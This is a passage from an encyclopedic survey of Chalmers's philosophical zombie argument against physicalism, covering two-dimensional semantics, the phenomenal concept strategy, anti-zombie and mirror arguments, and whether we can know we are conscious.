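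Chalmers gives each expression two intensions, which are rules for applying it to possible worlds. The primary intension gives what the expression refers to in each world, supposing that world is our own. The secondary intension gives what it refers to in each world when we treat that world as a way things might have been, given what our own world is actually like. For a sentence, each intension gives truth or falsity instead of a referent.

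| | Our world | The XYZ-world |
|---|---|---|
| "Water", primary intension | H2O | XYZ |
| "Water", secondary intension | H2O | H2O, if there is any |
| "Water is not H2O", primary intension | false | true |
| "Water is not H2O", secondary intension | false | false |

To suppose that a world is our own, we also have to suppose that we are somewhere in it, because "water" refers to the stuff in the lakes around us. Chalmers therefore marks a person and a time in each world when he works out primary intensions.

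A sentence is primarily possible if its primary intension is true in at least one possible world, and secondarily possible if its secondary intension is. "Water is not H2O" is conceivable and primarily possible, but not secondarily possible. So someone who conceives of water that isn't H2O has a possible world in mind, the XYZ-world, and her only mistake would be to describe it as a world where water is something other than H2O.

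Chalmers argues that Kripke's other examples work in the same way. The ancient Greeks had separate names for the evening star and the morning star, Hesperus and Phosphorus, and both turned out to be Venus. Given that they are the same planet, no possible world has one without the other. But there is a possible world in which two different bodies appear in the evening and morning skies, and if that world turned out to be ours, we should say that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. He concludes that none of these examples counts against the principle that any conceivable sentence, meaning one that even perfect reasoning can't rule out, is primarily possible.

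### From water to zombies

If P and not-Q is conceivable, this principle implies that it is primarily possible. This means there is a world such that, if it turned out to be our own, we should accept that P is true and Q is false. It would be odd for the woman to suppose that she has no experience, but she can let Q be about her neighbour's experience instead.

This doesn't yet refute physicalism, which says that our world's physical properties could not have existed without experience. That is a claim about secondary possibility. The primary intension of "water is not H2O" is true in the XYZ-world, but that world contains no water that isn't H2O. Likewise, the world we have found might not contain our physics without our experience. It might instead lack something that merely resembles experience, or contain something that merely resembles our physics.

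Chalmers thinks the first option is implausible because, as Kripke argued, anything that feels like pain is pain. The primary and secondary intensions of "pain" therefore pick out the same thing in every world. Schroer's argument casts doubt on this claim, but Chalmers thinks his own argument doesn't need it to be true. Even if "pain" worked like "water" and referred to a brain state by way of how it feels, the world we have found would lack that feeling and ours would have it, so physics would not account for the feeling.

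The second option is harder to dismiss. Physicists identify mass only by what it does, so the primary intension of "mass" picks out whatever property plays that role in a given world. The secondary intension arguably picks out, in every world, the property that plays the role in ours. In another world a different property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", might play it. Such a world could have all the structure that P describes and still contain no mass, just as the XYZ-world contains no water. Perhaps zombies are possible only in worlds with schmass instead of mass.

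Chalmers builds this option into the final form of the argument:

1. P and not-Q is conceivable.
2. If P and not-Q is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If P and not-Q is primarily possible, then either it is secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
4. If P and not-Q is secondarily possible, physicalism is false.
5. So physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

By step 2, some world has the structure of our physics without our experience. Step 3 depends on whether any such world also has the intrinsic properties of our matter. If one does, it is a full physical duplicate of our world without our experience, and physicalism is false. If none does, the structure of our world isn't enough for experience, but the structure and the intrinsic properties together are, as Russellian monists believe. Physicalists can therefore escape the argument by accepting Russellian monism.

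The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Russellian monists who take this way out seem unable to explain why the intrinsic properties of our matter give rise to experience while properties that play the same role in other worlds do not. In 2010, Philip Goff offered an argument meant to rule out the Russellian response. He argued that if ghosts, which have experience but no physical nature at all, are possible, then physicalism is false even in its Russellian form. Physicalists can reply in much the same ways as they reply to the argument from zombies.

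### Strong necessities

A physicalist who accepts premise 1 and doesn't want to be a Russellian monist has to reject step 2. She must say that when we conceive of zombies, we have no possible world in mind, not even one we are describing wrongly. The statement "if P, then Q" would then be true in every possible world, even if we suppose that world is our own, although nobody could establish it by reasoning alone. Chalmers calls such a statement a strong necessity.

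"Water is H2O" is not a strong necessity, because its primary intension is false in the XYZ-world. Comparing experience to water therefore does not help physicalists. This is the most effective part of Chalmers's argument, because most of the physicalists he was answering had relied on examples like water. Chalmers reports that Loar already thought the link between brains and experience was a special case, and that Hill and McLaughlin appeared to agree.

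Two other proposed strong necessities concern God and the laws of nature. Some theists believe that God exists in every possible world but that nobody can prove it by reasoning alone. If they are right, a godless world is conceivable but impossible. Some philosophers also hold that no possible world has basic laws different from ours, even for schmass. Chalmers rejects both views and says that neither would help physicalists. A God who existed in every possible world would accompany all the physical facts without being physical. Likewise, experience could accompany certain brain states in every possible world and still be nonphysical.

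Stephen Yablo used the example of God to argue against Chalmers's principle that whatever is conceivable is possible. It seems conceivable that a necessarily existing God exists, and also conceivable that none does. If the principle is true, both are possible. But on the standard logic of possibility, if a necessarily existing God is possible, then such a God exists in every possible world, so it can't also be possible that there is none. Chalmers answers that a necessarily existing God isn't conceivable. One can conceive of a God, but to conceive that this God exists necessarily, one has to suppose that a godless world is conceivable but impossible, and therefore that the principle is false. He thinks a perfect reasoner could see that the principle is true, and so would not find this conceivable. His reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the principle.

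Another test comes from the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. If it is true but even a perfect reasoner couldn't know it, then its falsehood is conceivable but impossible. Chalmers counts this among the most serious challenges to his principle. He replies that it is far from clear that the hypothesis is definitely true or false, or that a perfect reasoner couldn't settle it.

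Chalmers can also fall back on a weaker principle, that only positive conceivability implies possibility. He calls something positively conceivable if one can coherently imagine a situation in which it is the case, and he thinks zombies pass this test. We can't rule out that the continuum hypothesis is false, but that doesn't mean we can clearly imagine a situation in which it is false. The mathematical examples are therefore not counterexamples to the weaker principle, and the zombie argument still works with it. But premise 1 then has to say that zombies are positively conceivable, which is harder to defend. Marcus denied that they are, arguing that we cannot imagine an absence of experience.

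### One kind of possibility or two

Removing counterexamples doesn't prove the principle, as Hill and McLaughlin pointed out. Chalmers therefore asks why philosophers talk about possible worlds. One reason is to make sense of how people reason. A physicist looking for the laws of nature considers how things would be under various laws, most of which turn out not to hold. To describe her thoughts, we need worlds with those other laws, even if someone insists that they are not "really" possible. Likewise, we need zombie worlds to describe what people think when they argue about zombies.

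So everyone needs a world for each coherent hypothesis. Two-dimensional semantics explains Kripke's examples using only these worlds. A physicalist who believes in strong necessities must add that some of these worlds, including the zombie worlds, are not metaphysically possible. Chalmers thinks this separate notion of metaphysical possibility explains nothing more, and he asks how anyone could know about it. If possibility has nothing to do with what is conceivable, he sees no reason why there shouldn't be only one metaphysically possible world, or only 37.

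A physicalist can answer that she does have a reason to exclude zombie worlds, because she has evidence that pain is pattern B, and if it is, such worlds are impossible. She may add that identities don't need the kind of explanation that laws do. We can ask why a law holds because it connects two different things, but on her view pain and pattern B are the same thing.

But we can usually explain why two descriptions apply to one thing. An astronomer who tracks Venus's orbit can show why it appears sometimes in the evening and sometimes in the morning. Chalmers thinks that someone who knew all the physical facts and her own place in the world could work out in a similar way that water is H2O, but not that pain is pattern B. Even if pain is pattern B, he says, a theory of experience would have to take that identity as basic, much as his own theory takes certain laws as basic.

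Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that water is so different from experience. They argued in 1999 that even an ordinary truth such as "water boils at 100 degrees" doesn't follow from the microphysical facts by reasoning alone. If they are right, failing to deduce something from physics doesn't suggest that it is non-physical. Chalmers and Frank Jackson defended the deduction in 2001. Chalmers also points out that nobody can clearly imagine a liquid that matches water molecule for molecule but isn't water, while many people think they can imagine a zombie. A physicalist who accepts that difference needs to explain what is special about experience, or about the way we think of it.

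### A gap in our concepts

Loar argued that the special feature lies in our concepts. A hiker might learn to spot a certain cactus without knowing its name or biology. She thinks of it as "one of those", and Loar would call this a recognitional concept. A botanist may have a theoretical concept of the same species, and neither could discover by reflection that their concepts refer to the same plant. Loar thought that our concepts of our own experiences are also recognitional, and that they can refer to the same properties as a neuroscientist's theoretical concepts. He wrote that properties are "constituted by the world and not by our concepts".

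Loar also recognised that the hiker picks out the cactus by one of its effects, the way it looks to her, while the woman thinking about her pain picks it out by the pain itself. He used this difference to explain why the case of pain is unlike that of water.

Chalmers objects that the difference undermines the comparison. We can understand why the hiker and the botanist have the same plant in mind, because the botanist's plant causes the hiker's visual experience. If nothing like this connects the woman's concept of pain with the neuroscientist's concept of pattern B, the cactus example gives us no reason to think that they refer to the same thing. They still might, as Loar claims, but his account doesn't explain how.

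Other physicalists described the special feature differently. In 2005, Daniel Stoljar named their shared approach the "phenomenal concept strategy", after phenomenal concepts, which we use to think about how our experiences feel. In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet say that however much physical information a person has, she can always intelligibly think that all of it might be true while this feeling was absent. They take this to be a fact about her concepts that gives us no reason to reject physicalism.

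David Papineau suggested a version in which a phenomenal concept contains the state it refers to, much as a quotation contains the word it mentions. The woman's thought then has the form "that state: ...", with the pain itself filling the gap. A thought about neurons contains no pain, even if it is about the same state, which may be why the two thoughts seem to be about different things.

Physicalists who use the strategy therefore admit a gap between physical descriptions and descriptions of experience. They hope to explain the gap by a psychological feature of people, and then explain that feature physically. If they succeeded, they would have a physical explanation of why experience seems impossible to explain physically.

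### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that no version of the phenomenal concept strategy can succeed. He asks whether we can conceive of someone who is physically identical to us but lacks the special feature the strategy says we have, whatever that feature is. His argument also uses the idea of a person's epistemic situation, which includes whether her beliefs are true, whether they are justified, and whether they tell her anything substantial.

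1. Either it is conceivable that P is true and C is false, or it is not.
2. If it is conceivable, then C is not physically explicable, because P leaves open whether C is true.
3. If it is not conceivable, then zombies have the special feature too.
4. Zombies do not share our epistemic situation.
5. If zombies have the feature but do not share our epistemic situation, then the feature does not explain that situation.
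6. So either C is not physically explicable, or it does not explain our epistemic situation.

The argument's only assumption about zombies is that they are conceivable, which these physicalists accept. It also uses a particular standard of explanation, on which a good physical explanation of something shows why it had to follow from the physical facts. If we can still conceive of those facts without the thing being explained, the explanation falls short. By this standard, physics doesn't explain experience, and the strategy was supposed to account for that gap.

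The argument depends most on step 4, which Chalmers supports with the example of Mary, a scientist who grew up in a black-and-white room, and her zombie twin. When Mary first sees a tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. Her twin learns to sort red things from green ones, and can perhaps think "I am in this state now". But it doesn't learn what seeing red is like, because seeing red isn't like anything for the twin.

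Papineau's proposal illustrates the dilemma. Suppose an engineer builds a system whose thoughts can contain some of its own internal states. She then replaces one of these states with one made of different material that has the same causes and effects. She has no reason to expect the system's knowledge to change. It can still think "I am in that state", but it has no insight into what the state is like. Chalmers calls this a thin account of phenomenal concepts, because it leaves out what Mary learns. If the engineer says instead that the state inside the thought is an experience, that could explain how the system might know what the state is like. But this thick account assumes experience from the start, so it doesn't explain experience physically.

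Some physicalists preferred a thin account on which Mary's discovery is like finding out the time. A person could know every objective fact about the world and still not know that it is now eight o'clock, yet nobody concludes that the time is non-physical. Chalmers replied that this sort of ignorance disappears from another point of view. A historian who knew all the physical facts would not wonder whether it had been eight o'clock at that moment, but might still have no idea what it was like for Mary to see the tomato. That is a good reason to think that Mary learns more than which state she is in.

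A physicalist can also deny step 4. Perhaps Mary's twin has something that plays the same part in its life as experience plays in ours, and gains equally good knowledge of that. Papineau's remarks about a silicon zombie suggest this view. Chalmers answers that this may describe some conceivable creature, but not a zombie as ordinarily conceived, because a zombie's inner life is much poorer than ours, not just different. Ross (2013), in *Inconceivable Minds*, agrees that the strategy requires zombies to share our epistemic situation. But she argues that the usual way of interpreting their beliefs to meet this requirement leads to minds that are themselves inconceivable. She takes this as a reason for physicalists to reconsider whether zombies are conceivable.

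Murillo-Lara raises a different objection to step 4. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have, so if sharing our epistemic situation requires having all our mental states, they fail to share it for that reason alone. We then couldn't infer from their failure whether C explains our situation. This is a fair reason not to define "epistemic situation" too broadly, but Chalmers defines it by the truth and justification of corresponding beliefs and doesn't require zombies to have all our mental states.

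### Balog's reply

Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) accepts much of the dilemma but denies that it harms physicalism. On her account of phenomenal concepts, which resembles Papineau's, the woman's thought about her present pain is about pain because it contains that pain. Balog holds that this lets the woman grasp what the pain is like without thinking of it as a brain state.

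Balog then points out that we can describe this special feature in two ways. We can say that the woman's thought contains a pain or, if physicalism is true, that it contains pattern B. The first description explains how the woman knows what her pain is like, but studying physics doesn't show us why it must be true. The second follows from the physical facts but doesn't explain her knowledge. So C fails one of Chalmers's two tests under each description. Balog answers that both may still describe a single fact, just as "pain" and "pattern B" may name a single state.

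If so, the dilemma reveals another gap between descriptions, of the same kind as the one we began with. Chalmers can infer a non-physical fact from this gap only by assuming that whatever is conceivable is possible, which the physicalist disputes. Balog adds that if this principle is true, we should be able to know it by reasoning alone, so its falsity should be inconceivable. But she thinks the strategy gives us a coherent picture of a physical world in which people can still conceive of zombies. That makes the principle conceivably false, and therefore false. Chalmers would deny that the picture remains coherent under perfect reasoning, as he does for a necessary God.

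Balog is right that the dilemma adds no independent reason to reject physicalism. Chalmers says that accepting a gap between physics and our phenomenal concepts is the most reasonable response for a physicalist, and that it doesn't immediately refute physicalism. But a physicalist who accepts it gives up the most attractive prospect of the strategy, a physical explanation that makes clear why the gap exists. Balog thinks reasoning alone compels neither side to give way, and she doesn't claim to have proved physicalism.

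In a separate 1999 argument, she had imagined zombie philosophers defending the zombie argument in their own world, where physicalism is true. Other critics have argued for physicalism using "anti-zombies", duplicates of us whose physical nature alone makes them conscious.

### What philosophers think

David Bourget and Chalmers asked professional philosophers about zombies in the PhilPapers Survey in 2009 and again in 2020. The options were "inconceivable, conceivable but not metaphysically possible, or metaphysically possible?" These are the shares of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each option.

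| | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 36% | 37% |
| Metaphysically possible | 23% | 24% |
| Inconceivable | 16% | 16% |

Most of the remaining respondents, about a quarter in each survey, were undecided, found the question unclear or gave some other answer. The 2009 figures come mainly from philosophers at leading departments, while the 2020 survey covered a much wider group, so the similar results don't show that individual philosophers kept the same opinions. In both years about six in ten accepted that zombies are conceivable, but more of them denied that zombies are possible than accepted it.

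## Parallel arguments against the zombie argument, 1999 to 2017

Most critics of premise 2 try to explain how something conceivable could be impossible. Others instead reuse the form of the zombie argument to reach a conclusion that Chalmers can't accept. Such a parallel can show that an argument fails even if nobody knows exactly where it goes wrong.

### Philosophers in the zombie world

People in a zombie world write the same books as we do, so a zombie Chalmers defends the zombie argument. But if that world contains nothing non-physical, physicalism is true there and the zombie's conclusion is false. Balog (1999), in *Conceivability, Possibility, and the Mind-Body Problem*, uses this to argue that the real Chalmers's argument is unsound too.

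This doesn't follow immediately, because the zombie's premises might be false in his world even if the same sentences are true in ours. Balog has to show that if Chalmers's premises are true, the zombie's are as well. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the zombie argument is sound. Then there is a possible world with all of our physics and nothing else, where nobody has any experience.
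2. In that world, a zombie Chalmers gives the same argument in the same words.
3. His words mean what ours do, except for his words about experience. His word "pain" refers to the brain state that leads him to use it.
4. So when he says that people are sometimes in pain, he is right.
5. He can't deduce this from physics by reasoning alone, any more than we can deduce that people feel pain.
6. So he can conceive of a world that has his physics but none of what he calls pain.
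7. If whatever is conceivable is possible, his argument is sound and physicalism is false in his world.
8. But his world is purely physical, so physicalism is true in it.
9. Steps 7 and 8 contradict each other, so the zombie argument isn't sound.

Some philosophers would object that only conscious beings can mean anything by their words. Balog answers that the argument also works with a partial zombie, which never feels pain but has all our other experiences. Such a creature can think, and it says it is in pain whenever we do.

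Step 3 is the most controversial. Balog points out that when the zombie says he has a headache, he takes an aspirin, and his friends cite his headache to explain his behaviour. Whenever he uses the word "headache", he is in the same brain state as Chalmers with a headache. If the word referred to nothing, zombies would be hopelessly deluded about their inner lives. It can't refer to non-physical pain either, because the zombie's world contains none.

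Chalmers replies that a zombie who says "I am conscious" is wrong. He imagines a debate in the zombie world, where zombie Chalmers says that felt qualities exist and zombie Dennett denies it. Chalmers objects that Balog's account implies that zombie Chalmers is right, when surely zombie Dennett is right in that world.

In *Illuminati, zombies and metaphysical gridlock*, Balog answers that the two zombies are arguing about the states they call pains, which exist, and not about our pains, which neither of them can refer to. Zombie Chalmers is wrong to think these states are non-physical, but zombie Dennett is also wrong to deny that they exist. She adds that if physicalism is true, the real Chalmers has made the same mistake about our pains.

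Both philosophers agree that zombie Chalmers is mistaken, but they disagree about what the mistake is. He may be wrong about what his pain is, as sailors who called whales fish were wrong about what whales are. In that case his word "pain" refers to something real, and step 3 is true. Or he may be wrong that he has pain at all, as people who accused their neighbours of being witches were wrong because there were no witches. In that case the argument fails. Chalmers thinks that the felt quality of pain is part of our concept of it, so the second reading is natural for him.

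Balog gives another example, which doesn't depend on what zombies mean by their words. She imagines yogis who can directly detect one of their own brain states, which they call "flurg". Detecting it doesn't feel like anything, and they have no idea how they do it. They can't deduce from physics that a flurg occurred at noon, so they can conceive of a world with the same physics but no flurgs. If whatever is conceivable is possible, such a world is possible. But a flurg is a brain state, so a world with the same physics must also have flurgs, and the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible is false.

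A defender of the principle could say that flurgs are like water. A yogi who knew all the physics could look for the brain state that makes her say "flurg", just as chemists investigated the liquid in the lakes. Balog stipulates that yogis don't think of a flurg under any such description, but that makes it hard to see what they understand by the word. Balog later came to think that yogis wouldn't find the argument persuasive. They have no grasp of what a flurg is, whereas we seem to know what pain is by feeling it.

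She now accepts that this limits her 1999 argument, which works if "conceivable" only means that reasoning alone can't rule something out. But Chalmers can use positive conceivability instead, which requires a clear conception of the situation. The zombie's concept of pain gives him no grasp of the brain state it refers to, so he can't clearly conceive of that state's absence. The first premise of the zombie's argument is then false, which makes his argument unsound for a reason that doesn't affect ours.

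### Anti-zombies

Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, sets out an argument for physicalism that has the same form as the zombie argument against it and avoids the question of what zombies mean. An anti-zombie is a physical duplicate of one of us that has the same experiences but no non-physical properties. Its universe is a physical duplicate of ours and contains nothing else. Physicalists believe that we are anti-zombies.

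| | Zombie argument | Anti-zombie argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zombies are conceivable. | Anti-zombies are conceivable. |
| 2 | If zombies are conceivable, they are possible. | If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are possible. |
| 3 | If zombies are possible, experience is non-physical. | If anti-zombies are possible, experience is physical. |
| 4 | So experience is non-physical. | So experience is physical. |

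The mere possibility of anti-zombies could show that our own experience is physical, because their physics is the same as ours. If that physics alone is enough for pain in their world, it is enough in ours. We might also have a second, non-physical set of experiences, but Frankish sees no reason to believe that we do.

Zombies and anti-zombies can't both be possible. Suppose we take away everything non-physical from our world, if there is anything to take away. Frankish points out that only one possible world fits the result, and its inhabitants either have experiences or they don't. If they do, physics is enough for experience and zombies are impossible. If they don't, anti-zombies are impossible. So at least one of these claims must be false:

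- Whatever is conceivable is possible.
- Zombies are conceivable.
- Anti-zombies are conceivable.

An interactionist might object that if experience moves our bodies, a purely physical world would not unfold as ours does. Frankish replies that the same conflict arises if we apply both arguments to a world that looks like ours but is causally closed.

Chalmers has to give up the third claim. Frankish thinks the natural choice is to give up the first, in which case both arguments fail because they depend on it. So a successful parallel would show that we can't infer possibility from conceivability in this way, but not that physicalism is true. A physicalist could instead keep the first claim, deny that zombies are conceivable and use the anti-zombie argument to support her view. But she would need a separate reason to think zombies are inconceivable, such as a good argument for functionalism.

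### Are anti-zombies conceivable?

Peter Marton in 1998 and Scott Sturgeon in 2000 had already given similar arguments. They started from the premise that it is conceivable that the physical facts necessitate experience. That is a claim about every possible world, like the claim that God exists necessarily. Chalmers says he could exclude such claims by applying his principle only to what individual worlds contain. This restriction would not help against Frankish, because he asks us to conceive of a single world where pain is, for example, a brain state.

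Chalmers prefers a different reply to Marton and Sturgeon, which would also apply to Frankish. He says that physicalism about experience may be conceivable at first sight, but isn't obviously conceivable in any stronger sense, since many people find it very hard to imagine that experience is a physical process. He adds, as in his reply to Yablo, that a perfect reasoner would see that his principle is true. If she also saw that zombies were conceivable, she could work out that physicalism was false, and so would not find physicalism conceivable.

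Frankish points out that the last step works equally well in reverse. If the principle is true and anti-zombies are conceivable, a perfect reasoner could work out that zombies are impossible, and so would not find them conceivable. He also denies that it matters how hard something is to imagine. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, but reasoning alone doesn't rule out either.

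The two cases do seem to differ. Someone who pictures a body in pain, with no soul or anything else added, hasn't necessarily conceived of an anti-zombie, because a dualist could picture the same scene and say that the pain is itself something extra. But zombies have a similar problem. Marcus argued that leaving pain out of the picture isn't the same as imagining its absence. If pain is pattern B, anyone who imagined the neurons has already included pain in the picture.

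In *Why phenomenal zombies are conceivable whereas anti-zombies are not*, Sepetyi sides with Chalmers. He argues that the idea of an anti-zombie is probably incoherent unless the facts about experience follow from the physical facts by reasoning alone. If they do follow, zombies are inconceivable and physicalists don't need the anti-zombie argument. However, many physicalists will not accept that anti-zombies require any such deduction, because they think pain can be a brain state even though nobody could deduce this from physics.

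### Mirror arguments

Campbell, Copeland and Deng argue in *The Inconceivable Popularity of Conceivability Arguments* (2017) that every conceivability argument, including the zombie argument, has a "mirror argument" that contradicts it. They apply this to Descartes's argument that the mind is distinct from the body, Kripke's argument about pain and an argument for the existence of God.

The mirror argument against God relies on the same conflict as Yablo's example. A theist infers that a necessarily existing God is real because such a God is conceivable, and an atheist can infer in the same way that no such God exists because its nonexistence is also conceivable.

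The mirror of the zombie argument begins with the claim that a purely physical world with our experiences is conceivable, and concludes that such a world is possible. To resist this, a dualist needs a reason to think that such a world involves a contradiction. Campbell and colleagues say that if her reason is good enough, she could use it to refute physicalism directly, without mentioning zombies. They compare her to a burglar who finds a window latched, breaks down the door, unlatches the window from inside, and then goes back out to climb in through it. Frankish had made the same point when he called the zombie argument either unsound or redundant.

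Mathematics gives a clear example. Before anyone had proved Fermat's last theorem, one person could have said that its falsehood seemed conceivable, so it was possible, so the theorem was false. Another could have argued in the same way that it was true. Neither argument was any good. Wiles's proof settled the matter, and after that nobody needed to argue from what seemed conceivable.

The charge of redundancy goes too far, though. If a dozen witnesses saw a woman in Paris on Tuesday, we can reject a neighbour's claim to have seen her in London at the same time without separate evidence that he made a mistake. Similarly, a dualist could reject the claim that anti-zombies are conceivable if there were much better reasons to accept both Chalmers's principle and the conceivability of zombies.

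The zombie argument is probably not much better supported than the anti-zombie argument. Chalmers's five arguments support the conceivability of zombies, but many physicalists already accept that. They have to choose between his principle linking conceivability to possibility and the conceivability of anti-zombies. The principle is disputed, whereas anti-zombies are conceivable as long as perfect reasoning can't refute physicalism about experience. Someone who finds no contradiction in physicalism therefore has a fair reason to doubt the principle.

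### Shombies, zoombies and inaccessible worlds

In 2010, Richard Brown gave a version of the anti-zombie argument using what he called shombies, which are purely physical duplicates of us that have experiences. He also imagined zoombies, which match us in every non-physical respect but have no experience. If zoombies are possible, the non-physical facts are not enough for experience. A dualist can answer that our experiences are among the non-physical facts, so anything that matched us in every non-physical respect would have them too. But this answer assumes that experience is non-physical, which is the claim Brown used shombies to challenge.

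Brown thought that philosophers should give arguments of this kind less priority. Perhaps both zombies and shombies seem conceivable only because we know too little about the brain, and future science will show that one of them makes no sense. In *The Conceivability Wars*, Cortesi (2026) objects that the shombie argument is less neutral than it looks. Chalmers probably assumed that a person can grasp what pain essentially is by feeling it. Cortesi finds this very plausible, and argues that it conflicts with holding both that zombies are inconceivable and that experience is nothing over and above the physical. This is a problem for physicalists who use shombies to rule out zombies. Cortesi leaves open whether it also affects those who say that zombies are conceivable but impossible.

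In "Access Denied to Zombies" (2017), Gualtiero Piccinini granted that zombies are possible but questioned whether this refutes physicalism. Logicians often treat possibility as relative, so that something is possible relative to one world if it is true in a world "accessible" from it. Worlds are then like towns on several islands, with roads between the towns on each island but no bridges between islands. If the zombie worlds are on a different island from ours, they are possible worlds, but our world could not have been like them. As *Access Granted to Zombies* summarises his view, whether they are accessible from our world depends on whether physicalism is true here, and nobody can answer that without begging the question. He supported this with a parody of the zombie argument.

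The charge of circularity isn't quite fair to Chalmers, who infers that our world could have been a zombie world from the conceivability of zombies rather than just assuming it. Metaphysical possibility, as he and his critics normally use the term, also concerns how our own world could have been. In that sense, if zombie worlds are inaccessible, zombies are impossible, so Piccinini's proposal is another way of denying premise 2.

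Brown hoped that science might help to settle the matter, but Balog, in *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, doubts that it can if causal closure holds. Physicalists and dualists who accept closure expect the same behaviour and the same pairings of experiences with brain states. They disagree only about whether a law connects pain with pattern B or pain is itself a physical state. An experiment could support interactionism by finding a brain event that physical causes don't explain, but it couldn't decide between the other two views.

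Balog suggests that physicalism and dualism may both be true, because they describe the same reality with different concepts of property, law and possibility. Chalmers and his critics could then both be right about zombies, but only because they meant different things by "possible". Frankish's question about the purely physical world makes this hard to accept, since it seems its inhabitants must either feel pain or not.

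## Whether we can know we are not zombies, 1996 to 2022

The zombie argument counts against physicalism only if people have experiences, but Chalmers's zombie twin is as sure of having them as he is. Chalmers describes the twin in a passage of *The Conscious Mind* that Elitzur quotes in *Consciousness Makes a Difference*. The twin spends hours at a computer writing chapters on the mysteries of experience. It says it loves deep greens and purples, and it argues with zombie physicalists, who are right about their universe because nobody there has ever experienced anything.

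Physical causes alone explain what Chalmers's zombie twin writes. If causal closure holds, they also explain what Chalmers writes, whether or not he is conscious. He called this the paradox of phenomenal judgment.

### The argument from the twin

Shoemaker had argued in 1975 that nobody could know how her pains feel if the feel had no effect on her beliefs. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, restates the argument in terms of zombies, which makes it harder to answer. Applied to the woman with the coffee, it runs:

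1. The woman could have had a zombie twin.
2. The twin would believe that it was having an experience, and the same process would produce this belief as produces hers.
3. The twin's belief would be false and unjustified.
4. If a process could produce a false and unjustified belief in a twin, the same belief is unjustified in anyone who reaches it by that process.
5. So the woman's belief that she is having an experience is unjustified.

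One might object to step 3 that the twin's belief has some justification, since the twin reasons as carefully as she does. Chalmers doesn't think this objection would help much, because it would still be alarming if our beliefs about our experiences were no better justified than a zombie's.

### Chance and causal closure

Step 2 depends on causal closure but not on determinism. Suppose an atom in the woman's brain may or may not decay in the next second, and nothing settles which. If it decays, she will say the coffee tastes bitter, and otherwise she will say it tastes burnt. William Seager, in *Are Zombies Logically Possible?*, defines causal closure in a way that allows for such events. On his definition, two worlds that match physically now have exactly the same possible physical futures. So her twin may also say "bitter" or "burnt", and in either case will claim to taste something. The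 atom makes her words less predictable, but it doesn't give her experience any influence over them.

Now suppose that determinism is true but closure is false. A certain state of the woman's brain always causes a bitter taste, which is non-physical. The taste always makes certain neurons fire, which leads her to say that she tastes something bitter. The past and the laws of nature fixed her words before she was born. But without the taste, the laws of physics alone would not make those neurons fire. A duplicate without the taste could say the same thing only if its neurons fired without a cause or from some other cause, so a different process would produce its belief. In this world the woman believes that she is tasting something because she is, even though she could not have believed otherwise.

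Closure also allows an event to have two sufficient causes, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot. Seager points out that experience might be a second cause of what we say and do. The woman's taste would then help produce her belief, though her brain would have produced it anyway. This is consistent, but it would be strange if there were always a second cause when the first was already enough.

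### A world five minutes old

Step 4 seems too strong. The twin is only a possibility, and Chalmers thinks our laws of nature rule it out. Seager compares the twin to a universe that began five minutes ago, in exactly the state ours was in then. Such a universe involves no contradiction, and its inhabitants would wrongly think it was ancient, for the same reasons we think ours is. Yet we still know that our universe is old. Seager thinks that to count as knowledge, a belief must be true, fit with our other beliefs and stand up to new evidence, but it can still be a belief that someone could hold falsely.

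Seager gives the example of a trustworthy friend who says he was in Simcoe Hall, a university building, yesterday. The friend misspoke, and he was there the day before. His listener doesn't know that he was there yesterday, because he wasn't, but if he had been, the same words would have given her that knowledge. Seager thinks a zombie is in much the same position as the listener. If it suddenly acquired experience, nothing in its brain would change, but its false belief that it was conscious would become true and would count as knowledge.

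This is a good answer to step 4 as it stands. The mere possibility of a mistaken twin doesn't show that the woman is unjustified, any more than the possibility of a five-minute-old universe discredits geology. But the comparison fails in an important way, because in an old universe past events cause the evidence we have of them, as when eating breakfast leaves a memory. The five-minute-old universe is an exception, in which the evidence exists without its usual cause. If experience has no physical effects, it doesn't cause the physical process behind the woman's belief even in the normal case. If Seager's friend had picked a day at random and happened to name the right one, the listener's belief would be true, but she wouldn't know where he had been.

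An epiphenomenalist can reply that the woman's belief isn't a lucky guess, because the same brain process reliably causes both the belief and the experience. Falling air pressure likewise moves a barometer's needle and brings rain, so we can use the needle to predict rain even though the rain has no effect on it. This is a fair reply if reliability is enough for knowledge. However, people learned to trust barometers by checking them against the weather, and nobody can check the woman's beliefs about experience against experience without relying on more beliefs of the same kind.

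Seager also finds a difference that favours the woman. If she consciously believes that she isn't a zombie, she must be right, because zombies have no conscious beliefs, whereas she could consciously believe that the universe is old and be wrong. This is true, but any conscious belief, such as that it is Tuesday, would equally show that she isn't a zombie. She still needs to know that her belief is conscious, and her twin will say that its belief is conscious too.

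### Letting experience act on the brain

Physicalists can reject step 1. If the woman's pain is pattern B, her physical duplicate is in pain too, and pain helps produce both their beliefs. She then knows about her pain much as she knows about the hot cup, through its effects on her. Chalmers suggests that a similar doubt might arise if zombies were merely conceivable, since she could not then rule out being one by reasoning alone. But she can't learn that the cup is hot by reasoning alone either, and she doesn't have to rely only on reasoning to know about the cup or her pain.

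In *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*, Braddock argues that Chalmers gives no good reason to accept step 1. We can easily believe that a silicon copy of a person might lack experience, because silicon might do the same job in another way. Braddock objects that this isn't true of a copy with neurons, and that anyone who accepts such a zombie has already assumed that experience does nothing. Like Perry's similar objection, this goes too far as a criticism of the zombie argument, because interactionists can accept that zombies are possible. But it is right about the twin in step 2, which has to reach its belief by the same process as the woman.

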